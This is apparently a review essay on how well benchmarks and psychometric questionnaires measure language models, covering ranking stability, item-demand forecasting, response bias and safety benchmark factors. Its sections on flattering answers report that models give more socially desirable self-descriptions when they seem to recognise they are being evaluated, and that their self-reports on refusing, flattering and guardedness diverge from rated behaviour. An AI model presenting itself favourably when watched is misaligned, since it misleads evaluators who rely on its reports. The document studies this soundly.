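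It is hard to tell how much of a model's lead comes from practice. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model built for mathematics, with versions that other developers had fine-tuned to reason better. Those developers had reported an average lead of 27 points over the original. Wang and Heckel gave every model the same preparation. They trained it on one solved example to teach the format, then had it answer the benchmark's questions repeatedly and rewarded whichever answer it gave most often, without using the answer key. Afterwards the fine-tuned versions had almost no lead, except for those trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

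Wang and Heckel infer that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But their second step gives the original model practice in solving mathematical problems, so it may have taught the model to reason better instead of uncovering an ability it already had. They also trained on half of a benchmark and got nearly the same scores on the other half. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorised particular questions, but it is consistent with both explanations.

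### Many tasks and close races

Language models also have to be ranked over many tasks at once, and Hardt points out that adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses to it on the third, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Then two weak models join. Both beat A on the third task, pushing it down to fourth place there, but neither beats B on any task. A's average becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging accuracy instead of ranks avoids this, but brings back the problem of how to weight the tasks.

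The choice of items affects rankings most when models' scores are close. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored models on items that behave alike across model families (those with little differential item functioning). The overall rankings barely moved, with τ between 0.90 and 0.95. Yet in four of five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of cross-family pairs that had been within one point of each other swapped places, which was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with comparable random selections of items.

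Shortening a benchmark has a similar effect. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025), short tests could distinguish models with about 7 billion parameters from models with about 70 billion, but failed to preserve about a third of the comparisons between models of similar size. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that changing the mix of subjects can change which model a user would select, even when the leaderboard changes little overall. So the stability that Hardt describes is much stronger evidence for ranking one generation of models above the previous one than for ranking the first-place model above the second.

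### Benchmarks as engineering aids

A development team that doesn't care about leaderboards may still use a benchmark to test a change in how it trains a model. It runs a few hundred questions and keeps the change if the score goes up. Jo and Wilson present this approach as opposed to their own view. Its supporters value accuracy because anyone can compute and explain it, and they tolerate some vagueness about what it measures as long as accuracy correlates with later performance or the developers' own impressions.

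Wording effects, which Jo and Wilson consider so damaging, do less harm here. If the benchmark's format takes s points off both versions of a model, the shift cancels in the comparison:

(θ₁ − s) − (θ₂ − s) = θ₁ − θ₂

Jo and Wilson found that one phrasing can help some models and hurt others, but those models came from different developers. Two versions of the same model are more likely to share a bias, unless the change the team is testing affects how the model handles the format.

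CIFAR-10 shows how useful a benchmark can be for ranking and prediction. Hardt recounts that developers often tried out designs on its tiny pictures, which took little compute, and trained only the promising ones on ImageNet. Researchers later confirmed that the two benchmarks rank popular models in much the same order.

Jo and Wilson don't call this use illegitimate, but they reply that it still involves assumptions about which differences in scores matter and which are noise, and that stating those assumptions need not slow anyone down. They worry most about scores reused for another purpose. Hardt mentions chief executives who recite their company's MMLU score to shareholders. An investor has no score from a second version of the model to compare it with, so errors common to both scores can't cancel out, and the score has to be meaningful by itself.

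A buyer faces the same problem, because the best of ten systems may still not be good enough. The top ImageNet model scored 82.9% on the original images and 72.2% on the new ones. A company that needed 80% accuracy would have chosen the right model from the original scores, but the model would have fallen short on the new images. Some evaluators therefore look for absolute measures. The evaluation organisation METR, for example, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time.

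### Prediction as the standard

Guilford's view of validity as correlation also has modern supporters. Jo and Wilson describe the view that benchmarks should predict real outcomes, such as failures in deployment, safety incidents or user satisfaction, whether or not anyone can interpret the scores. They agree that outcomes are the final test. But they also want a theory of capability, because it specifies what the score should predict, and a failure is harder to trace without one.

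Researchers can hold questionnaires to this standard too, by comparing a model's account of itself with its behaviour. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) applied it to capability tests of commonsense reasoning. The study gave 23 open models four well-known benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and eight other tasks that should draw on the same everyday knowledge. These tasks included working out what a character falsely believes, recognising sarcasm and judging whether a sequence of physical events is possible.

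Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a simple correlation between commonsense scores and performance on another task would prove little. Gevers and Daelemans therefore asked whether commonsense scores improved predictions that already used each model's size and its results on tests of grammar, mathematics and science. They fitted the predictions on five families of models and tested them on the sixth. The commonsense scores improved predictions consistently for tasks on false beliefs and physical plausibility, less consistently for four other tasks, and hardly at all for sarcasm or a test of social and emotional inference. A benchmark of social situations did not predict performance on social tasks especially well. Corrected versions of the benchmarks, with ambiguous items removed or reworded, predicted no better than the originals.

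Some of the failures may come from the criterion. The social and emotional test had only 31 items, so a model's score of 50% would have a standard error of 9 points, and nothing can predict a very noisy outcome well. The eight tasks are also tests, stand-ins for real use, so a company would still have to check whether models that do well on them get fewer customer complaints.

### Predicting success from an item's demands

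*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt at prediction. It starts from what each item requires and forecasts success on single items instead of average scores. *Nature* published a later version in 2026 (AlphaGalileo, *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*). The details and figures below come from the 2025 preprint unless otherwise noted.

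Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating an item from 0 (no demand) to 5+ on one scale, with three example items for every level. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and modelling other minds. Five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, or how unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Each item also gets an unguessability score, which is the chance that a guess would fail.

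The researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and ran 15 language models on all of them. To find a model's ability on one scale, they proceed as follows:

1. They take the items on which no other demand is higher than the demand on that scale.
2. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve.
3. They read off the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

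Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. A model's 18 abilities form a profile, which anyone can compare with the demands of a new item. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail an item that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the item demands 4.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to forecast, from an item's 19 numbers, the chance that the model would succeed on it. They compared these forecasts with those of two programs that worked from the text of the question. One used standard numerical summaries of the words, and the other was a fine-tuned language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. AUROC is the chance that an item the model passed received a higher forecast than an item it failed, so guessing scores 0.5. Calibration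 error is the typical gap between forecast and actual success rates.

| Items to predict | Measure | Demand ratings | Word summaries | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Tasks left out of training | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration error | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
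| | Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

A model's average accuracy, the usual benchmark result, gives every item the same forecast, so its AUROC is 0.5. On familiar tasks, the demand ratings separate successes from failures no better than a fine-tuned language model does, but they do better on unfamiliar benchmarks, where prediction is most useful. This supports Wang and colleagues' claim that constructs help to predict performance on new tasks, and is evidence against the idea that a forecaster can do without them.

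Forecasts were worse for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested, with an AUROC of 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items. Microsoft's article on the project, *ADeLe*, highlights forecasts that were about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. For comparison, GPT-4o passed 71% of the preprint's items, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate on them.

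### A scale without a population

Sühr and colleagues thought AI evaluation might need a form of measurement without a fixed population, and the general scales come close to that. An item's difficulty comes from a rubric instead of a calibration sample, and a model's ability comes only from its own answers, so releasing a hundred new models changes neither. Ability also depends less on the choice of items than accuracy does. If a tester repeated the level-5 science items 500 times, Llama's accuracy on the science items would fall from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3.

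The rubrics describe what makes a task demanding in terms that people understand, but items may be hard for models for other reasons. Good forecasts are evidence that the ratings capture much of what makes items hard for models, but not that there are 18 separate abilities, since six of the scales predicted nearly as well as the full set. Zhou and colleagues also describe the abilities as lying on a ratio scale, on which 4 is twice as much as 2. Michell's objection to the Rasch scale applies here too, since accurate forecasts can't establish the spacing between levels.

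The method also depends on the model that applies the rubrics, GPT-4o. Five people rated a sample of items and settled their differences, and GPT-4o's agreement with their joint ratings averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, so its ratings might partly reflect what it finds hard. It was the most predictable model on familiar tasks, but the two programs that never saw the ratings also predicted its performance more accurately than any other model's, so this bias need not explain its predictability.

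Harder items will test the approach more severely. Some models still pass a good share of the level-5 items, and their estimated abilities lie above 5, beyond most of the data. Those estimates rest partly on the curves' built-in assumption that every model's success rate falls to zero by level 20. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10, but the people or models applying them will have to rate the demands of problems they may be unable to solve.

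## Evidence on whether questionnaires measure the same traits in people and models

Zhou and colleagues could check their demand ratings against whether models answered the items correctly. Personality and value questionnaires have no correct answers, so researchers need other evidence that the scores are valid.

If a questionnaire measures the same trait in language models as in people, answers to its items should correlate in the same way. For example, a model that agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool". The scores should also predict behaviour, so that a model with a low score for sexism writes fairer job references. Researchers who describe models by their questionnaire scores assume that both predictions hold, while critics such as Sühr and colleagues expect both to fail.

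### High consistency with poor fit

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave a 50-item personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. All three tended to agree with opposite statements. On a common five-point scale, GPT-4 scored 0.6 points higher on ordinary items than on reversed ones, and the other two models scored 1.5 points higher. GPT-4's gap was larger than that of 89% of people, which is unusual but within the human range.

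The researchers then gave the BFI-2 to the same models under 100 personas, each a few sentences about a fictional person. The items did not fall into the same five groups in the models' answers as they do in people's, even when the researchers dropped the personas and instead varied the answers by supplying the answer to the first question.

Yet the answers looked reliable. Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability from a single sitting, depends only on the number of items, n, and the average correlation between them, r:

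α = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Alpha values above 0.7 usually count as acceptable. When the models answered as personas, with a separate conversation for each item, alpha averaged 0.90 for GPT-4 and 0.85 for Llama 2, compared with 0.87 for people. But the five-trait structure fitted the models' answers badly. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is good, it scored 0.53 for GPT-4 and 0.29 for Llama 2.

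Alpha can be high when the fit is poor because an average conceals the pattern behind it. Suppose that the 12 items for one trait fall into two clusters of six. Items in the same cluster correlate 0.8 with one another, and items in different clusters correlate 0.1. Of the 66 pairs of items, 30 lie within a cluster and 36 lie across clusters, so the average correlation is

(30 × 0.8 + 36 × 0.1) / 66 = 0.42

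and alpha is 0.90. A tester who looked only at alpha would conclude that the 12 items measure one trait well, when they measure two nearly unrelated things. Alpha would also miss the opposite fault. If one general tendency drove all 60 answers, each trait's items would correlate with one another and have a high alpha, but the five traits would be indistinguishable.

People's answers to a similar questionnaire didn't fit the five-trait structure well either, scoring 0.71. A more detailed structure for the BFI-2, which divides each trait into three narrower parts, fit people's answers with a score of 0.90 and GPT-4's with a score of 0.50. This is a clear difference between people and models, but the evidence comes from three models that are now very old, and most of the variation in their answers came from personas.

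### Separating the trait from a habit of agreeing

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models without personas. They used a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also completed. They assumed that each test-taker has a trait level θ and a response bias b, which is a tendency to lean toward one end of the scale whatever the item says. On a five-point scale, the expected averages are then

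ordinary items: θ + b

reversed items: 6 − θ + b

The table applies this to neuroticism, with invented test-takers.

| Test-taker | θ | b | Average on "I worry" items | Average on "I keep my cool" items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Calm person | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model that leans toward agreeing | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Model that leans toward disagreeing | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

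The two people differ only in the trait, so one average is higher and the other lower in one person than in the other. Both averages shift in the same direction between the two models because the models differ only in bias. In a large group, the correlation ρ between the two averages shows whether trait or bias varies more. If trait and bias are unrelated, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance.

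For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and 0.68 in models, so bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of the differences between models. Across all five traits, the correlations ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 in people and from 0.61 to 0.81 in models, so bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of those between models. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item, but excluding them changed the results little.

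Some of the 56 models leaned toward disagreeing, which we wouldn't expect if developers had trained the models to please users and so made them agree with everything. Meyer and colleagues leave the cause open.

They also examined 24 measures of risk-taking, some questionnaires and some tasks such as choosing between lotteries. A task can have reversed items too, if the risky lottery is sometimes option A and sometimes option B. A model that tends to choose B regardless of risk will then look cautious on some problems and reckless on others.

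Across all 29 instruments, the proportion of reversed items correlated −0.95 with consistency in models, compared with −0.41 in people. When models answered instruments with few or no reversed items, the items correlated 0.61 on average and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was about zero and alpha was negative. A response bias would produce this pattern because it shifts scores on ordinary items in one direction and, once the tester has converted them, scores on reversed items in the other, so the correlations roughly cancel.

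The lottery tasks are weaker evidence than the questionnaires. In one task, people saw the options in random order but the models saw them in a fixed order. In another, the order of the options varied with whether the gamble involved gains or losses, so an apparent preference for one position could reflect an attitude to losses.

The percentages describe differences between models, so they depend on how much the models differ in the trait. If every developer trains its models to be calm and agreeable, the models will differ little in those traits, and even a modest bias will account for most of the differences in their scores. A reliable exam can become unreliable in a selective school for the same reason. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on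 openness and extraversion. Stronger models may therefore answer more like people do, but a questionnaire still couldn't rank them by a trait in which they barely differed.

### Studies that support the questionnaires

Some studies report better results. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a 13-item questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations. Five items cover how useful the recommendations are, four cover how easy they are to use, and four cover whether the respondent will buy from Amazon again. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 each completed the questionnaire 500 times, and 248 people completed it for comparison.

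The models' answers mostly met the usual standards for validity. Items about the same construct were closely related to each other in every model except Llama 2 (convergent validity). In all four models, items were more closely related to their own construct than to the other two (discriminant validity). As a test of what the researchers call predictive validity, usefulness and ease of use together explained between 18% and 44% of the variance in the models' intention to buy, compared with 60% in people.

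Their method of collecting answers makes these standards easier to meet. To get varied answers, they picked a random item, gave it a random answer from 1 to 7, and then asked the model the other items one by one while showing it all the earlier answers. No item was worded in the opposite direction, so a model that started from a 7 and kept its later answers close to the earlier ones would give strongly correlated answers even if it had no attitude to Amazon.

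A program that repeated its first answer throughout would have failed the discriminant test, because its scores on the three constructs would have been identical. But a program that copied its answer from the earlier item with the most similar wording could have passed all the tests. Many of the items are very alike, such as "It is easy to learn how to use product recommendations" and "It is easy to learn how product recommendations operate". A model could fail these tests, as Llama 2 partly did, but passing them mainly shows that a model recognises which questions belong together. That fits the researchers' stated interest in what they call psychological reasoning better than it fits a claim about the models' own attitudes.

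The study also did not compare the models' answers with their behavior, since it measured intention to buy with the same questionnaire. Within the questionnaire, ease of use predicted people's intentions about three times as strongly as usefulness did (0.65 against 0.22), whereas usefulness was the stronger predictor in every model. Li and colleagues counted this as agreement between models and people because all the relationships were positive.

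Work by Serapio-García and colleagues offers stronger support. They gave a personality questionnaire to 18 models under randomly chosen personas, and Jung and colleagues report that the questionnaire showed high reliability and validity for eight of them. The personas also affected the personality expressed in the models' writing. This connects questionnaire answers with behaviour, but the link may exist because a model told to act outgoing can do so in both its answers and its writing. It doesn't show that the questionnaire detects differences between models given no such instruction.

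In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave models information about real survey respondents and asked the models to answer a Big Five questionnaire as those people would. One model, Gemma-4-31B-it, reproduced the five groups of items however much information it had. But no model had the same loadings as people, and more than half of the items had clearly different loadings.

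### Flattering answers

Reversed items expose a habit of agreeing, but not a habit of giving the most flattering answer. A model that gives flattering answers will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", so its answers will be consistent and it will appear low in neuroticism. Psychologists call this habit social desirability bias, and people show it too.

In 2024, Salecha and colleagues found that models' answers to personality questionnaires moved toward the desirable end of each trait as the models saw more of the items. The shift was up to 1.2 standard deviations, according to Juan Manuel Contreras's summary in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. It was larger in more capable models and appeared to depend on evaluation awareness, the models' recognition that they were being evaluated.

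More recent scores look equally flattering. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness, while people averaged 3.55. For neuroticism, GPT-5 averaged 2.11 and people averaged 3.04. Their scores were closer on extraversion, which is less obviously a virtue, at 3.10 for GPT-5 and 3.18 for people. GPT-5 may actually behave conscientiously, but the scores would look the same if it had only learned to describe itself that way. The method of Meyer and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities either. If a bias toward favorable answers is equally strong in all models, it shifts their average scores without changing the differences between them.

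Repeating a questionnaire doesn't distinguish a trait from a habit of flattering oneself, because both can be stable. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models, five times each in English and in Chinese. Each model's answers were distinctive and stable enough to identify it. The models also shared a profile, scoring high on concern for others and low on dominance and harmful intent. Shao and colleagues attribute this profile to the models' training and don't treat it as evidence of a human-like personality.

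In the same study, 13% of the items had no usable answer even after repeated attempts. The rate was 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and it reached 36% on one extraversion scale. Some of these gaps were refusals or formatting errors, and others may mean the model treated the question as inapplicable to it. Two models' total scores are hard to compare when one model has no usable answer for a third of the questions.

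### Self-reports and behaviour

Behaviour is the best check on flattering answers. Jung and colleagues compared 17 models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with the models' responses to ordinary requests. To test for sexism, they asked the models to write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men, and counted the stereotyped words. To test for racism, they asked the models to recommend neighbourhoods to someone moving to a new city, and checked whether white users were offered better-off areas than Black users. To test morality, they asked for advice on everyday dilemmas.

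Scores on the different questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47, but with only 17 models, that is barely distinguishable from zero. None of the questionnaires predicted behaviour well. On the sexism and racism questionnaires, models with lower scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but the recommendation letters it wrote for women contained many words about warmth and kindness, which research on hiring associates with weaker recommendations.

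Jung and colleagues suggest that a direct question about a sensitive subject activates a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. They used only one rough behavioural measure for each attitude. The measure for sexism, a count of gendered words, captures only part of it. But if the questionnaires measured these attitudes in models as they do in people, the relationship between scores and behaviour should at least have been positive.

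Research on values gives similar evidence. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models' stated values correlated less than 0.3 with their behavior in a donation task. In the paper's own test, models choose between two defensible courses of action in a described situation. The ranking of 20 models stayed much the same when the researchers varied the role and the topic, even though scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. A stable ranking makes models comparable on the test, but a model's choice between two given options may still differ from what it does when it writes freely.

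All these failures could come from the construct mismatch that Sühr and colleagues describe, rather than from asking models about themselves. Contreras tested this explanation by building a questionnaire for language models:

1. Contreras listed 12 kinds of behaviour that researchers had observed to vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests, flattering the user and adding unrequested detail.
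2. For each, Contreras wrote 20 statements, about half of them reversed. One reads: "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for".
3. Each of 25 models from 17 developers rated every statement 30 times, in a new conversation each time.
4. A factor analysis of the first 15 rounds gave five factors. Contreras kept the 100 statements that clearly belonged to one of them.
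5. The other 15 rounds served to check the result.

To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 of the models' answers to 20 everyday prompts. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300, and three AI models rated all 2,500. The table shows how the results compare.

| Factor | What a high score describes | Alpha | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Correlation of human with AI ratings |
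|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Keeps to the request and withholds judgement | 0.97 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and quick to refuse | 0.94 | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original and opinionated | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The self-reports were highly consistent but were poor indicators of behaviour. Their average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the ratings explains only part of this, since even a perfect questionnaire could have had a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.78 with them. Guardedness is the most informative trait because the human ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as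 slightly more guarded.

Verbosity was a partial exception. Models that described themselves as wordy tended to seem wordy to people, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no relationship. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words the models wrote (0.12).

The new questionnaire also had high alphas and poor fit, as in 2023. On the same fit index, the five-factor structure scored at most 0.65 with all 100 statements and 0.81 with only six per factor, still below 0.95. The factors reappeared in the second 15 rounds, but these used the same 25 models, so this shows that those models answer consistently, not that other models share the structure. Few reversed statements for verbosity and boldness were kept in the selection, so a habit of agreeing could have raised the alphas for these factors, as Meyer and colleagues found with one-sided scales.

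With 25 models and 20 prompts, the study can't rule out a moderate relationship for any single factor, but its results make it harder to blame the human traits alone. The format of the questions may also matter. Contreras wrote 60 multiple-choice scenarios about the same 12 kinds of behaviour, and the models' ranking on those was almost unrelated to their ranking on the statements (a correlation of −0.07), even though both formats asked the models about themselves.

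AI raters can make a self-report look better than it is. Self-reports of responsiveness correlated 0.53 with AI ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference is barely statistically significant, and it was one of several comparisons. But a developer who checked the questionnaire against AI raters alone could have concluded that it worked.

### Why ability tests are different

A model's description of itself is poor evidence of how cautious it is, so a company that wants to know should have people rate samples of the model's work. Models may still have stable dispositions. Human and AI raters largely agreed about which models were guarded and which were bold, so the models did differ in ways that the questionnaires didn't capture.

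Most of the faults described here arise because questionnaire items have no correct answer. A model that always chooses option B can look extraverted or reckless on a badly balanced questionnaire. On a four-option exam with the correct answers spread evenly over the positions, it scores 25%, the same as guessing. Like reversed items on a questionnaire, this spread prevents a fixed habit of answering from earning a high score. A model also can't raise its exam score by describing itself favourably. It can agree that it is good at algebra without being able to solve an equation, but an algebra exam requires it to solve one, so its answer is an instance of the behaviour the tester wants to know about.

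Evidence that models describe themselves badly is not evidence that their scores on ability tests misrepresent how they solve problems. Ability tests can mislead for other reasons, such as leaked questions or a topic that covers too little of the ability. The poor self-descriptions also don't count against psychometric methods, since the researchers used those methods to discover that the questionnaires were failing.

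## Evidence on what benchmark scores measure

A correct answer shows that a model can answer that question, but not which ability it used. The model might answer a reasoning question from memory, or pass a test of social bias because it reads carefully. To address this, benchmark makers can argue for their interpretation of the scores, and other researchers can check it against the correlations between benchmarks.

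### How benchmark makers justify their scores

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, to 2,189. Screening by GPT-4o mini left 522, and human reviewers made the final selection. Then 29 experts answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. Second reviewers repeated the work for 46 papers, and agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate.

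| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with others for similar constructs | 35.2% |
| Compares it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be, so only about 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted one. The figure for validity evidence is generous because it counts papers that only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

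Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but its makers also presented it as a probe of informal reasoning and said that its difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension. A claim about reasoning would require evidence of how much each skill contributes to the scores.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Correlations between scores can help show whether a benchmark is good, even if its makers never argued for it. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several constructs by several methods. For example, a school might test reading and arithmetic, each with a multiple-choice paper and an oral exam. If scores on the two reading tests correlate despite the different formats, that is convergent evidence. If they correlate more strongly with each other than with the arithmetic scores, that is discriminant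 evidence. But if scores on the two multiple-choice papers correlate most strongly, they largely reflect skill at multiple choice.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this reasoning to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, grouping the benchmarks by the construct their makers had named. They dropped eight benchmarks because the models hardly differed on them or answer formatting distorted the rankings.

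Reasoning benchmarks ranked the models in similar ways, which is convergent evidence that they measure the same ability. But they agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another, so there was no discriminant evidence that they measure something other than knowledge. In predicting single answers, using a separate ability estimate for each benchmark instead of a shared one raised AUROC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. The mixed pairs should have gained more if these tests measured reasoning and knowledge as distinct abilities.

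Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, in that those sharing a label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often correlated weakly or even negatively. The label alone is therefore a poor guide to what a score means. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are bad, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a construct and whether they shared a scoring format. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a construct (0.275 against 0.138). Similarly, a benchmark's gender-bias score correlated more strongly with its own race-bias score than with gender-bias scores from other benchmarks.

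Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, may partly reflect reasoning ability. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a commercial model, but a better score may only mean that the new model reasons better.

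### From correlations to factors

Forty-eight benchmarks have 1,128 correlations between them, too many to interpret one by one. Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved dimensions that would reproduce them. With a single factor, each test has a loading λ, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂

Suppose three tests have correlations of 0.72 (first and second), 0.63 (first and third) and 0.56 (second and third). A single factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduces all three correlations. The factor explains 81%, 64% and 49% of the variance in the three tests (the squares of the loadings), or 65% on average. With more tests, a single factor usually can't reproduce every correlation, so researchers add a second or third.

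Each added factor improves the fit, so researchers need a rule for when to stop adding them. In parallel analysis, they generate random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keep a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in the random data. They also use fit indices, which measure how closely the factors reproduce the correlations between test scores, but the two methods can lead to different numbers of factors.

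Factor analysis calculates how strongly each test loads on each factor, but a researcher names the factor by looking at what its tests seem to share. Researchers also have some choice over the factors themselves, because a "mathematics" factor and a "language" factor can reproduce exactly the same correlations as a "general ability" factor and a "mathematics rather than language" factor. A factor's name is therefore a hypothesis that needs the same kinds of evidence as any other claim about a construct.

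### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected 192 models' answers to eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 items. They fitted a two-parameter curve to each item, adding constraints because the estimates were otherwise unstable. This gave them an ability estimate for each model on each benchmark. Their factor analysis used the 134 models with complete results.

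One factor explained 47% of the variance in these estimates, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. On a fit index where 0.95 is good, two factors scored 0.88 and three scored 0.97. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two. Rivera and colleagues use three, but they consider it firmly established only that at least two are needed.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How answers are scored |
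|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | A language model judges them |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A classifier or a similarity measure rates them |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A program searches for set phrases |

The last column suggests that the factors could instead reflect how the benchmarks were scored, since the three groups match the three ways of scoring exactly. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the refusal factor. Desai and colleagues also found that scoring format can outweigh the construct. Researchers could test this explanation by scoring all the answers with the same judge and repeating the analysis. Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names are "not necessarily validated constructs".

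The opposition within the refusal factor is harder to attribute to scoring, because language models graded the responses on all four benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench give higher scores for refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal, gives higher scores for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. The two refusal tests correlated 0.89 with each other, but −0.77 and −0.67 with OR-Bench-Hard. Desai and colleagues also found a strong inverse relationship between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks in their own set of models.

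An average of the three scores is therefore misleading. A program that refuses every request would score 100% on both refusal tests and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average "safety score" of 67%. A model that refuses 60% of the harmful requests and answers 75% of the harmless ones would average 65%. The program would rank higher because refusing raises the score on two of the three tests. With two over-refusal tests and one refusal test, the order would reverse.

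Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging makes the three tests consistent. Their average correlation rises from −0.18 to 0.78, and rankings from 25 adaptively chosen items then correlate 0.96 with the full ranking, up from 0.79. But the new average measures strictness, and a stricter model isn't necessarily safer or better. A single safety score still requires deciding how many wrongly refused requests are as bad as one harmful answer. Reporting refusal and over-refusal separately leaves that decision to the user.

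### Shortened safety tests

Rivera and colleagues also used the item curves to shorten the benchmarks, and tried the short versions on models left out of the fitting. Three fixed 25-item tests, one for each factor, ranked these models more accurately than random selections of 25 items did. The gain was large only for truthfulness, where the correlation with the full ranking was 0.83, compared with 0.67 for random items. The correlation was 0.94 compared with 0.90 for refusal strictness, and 0.89 compared with 0.87 for contextual harm.

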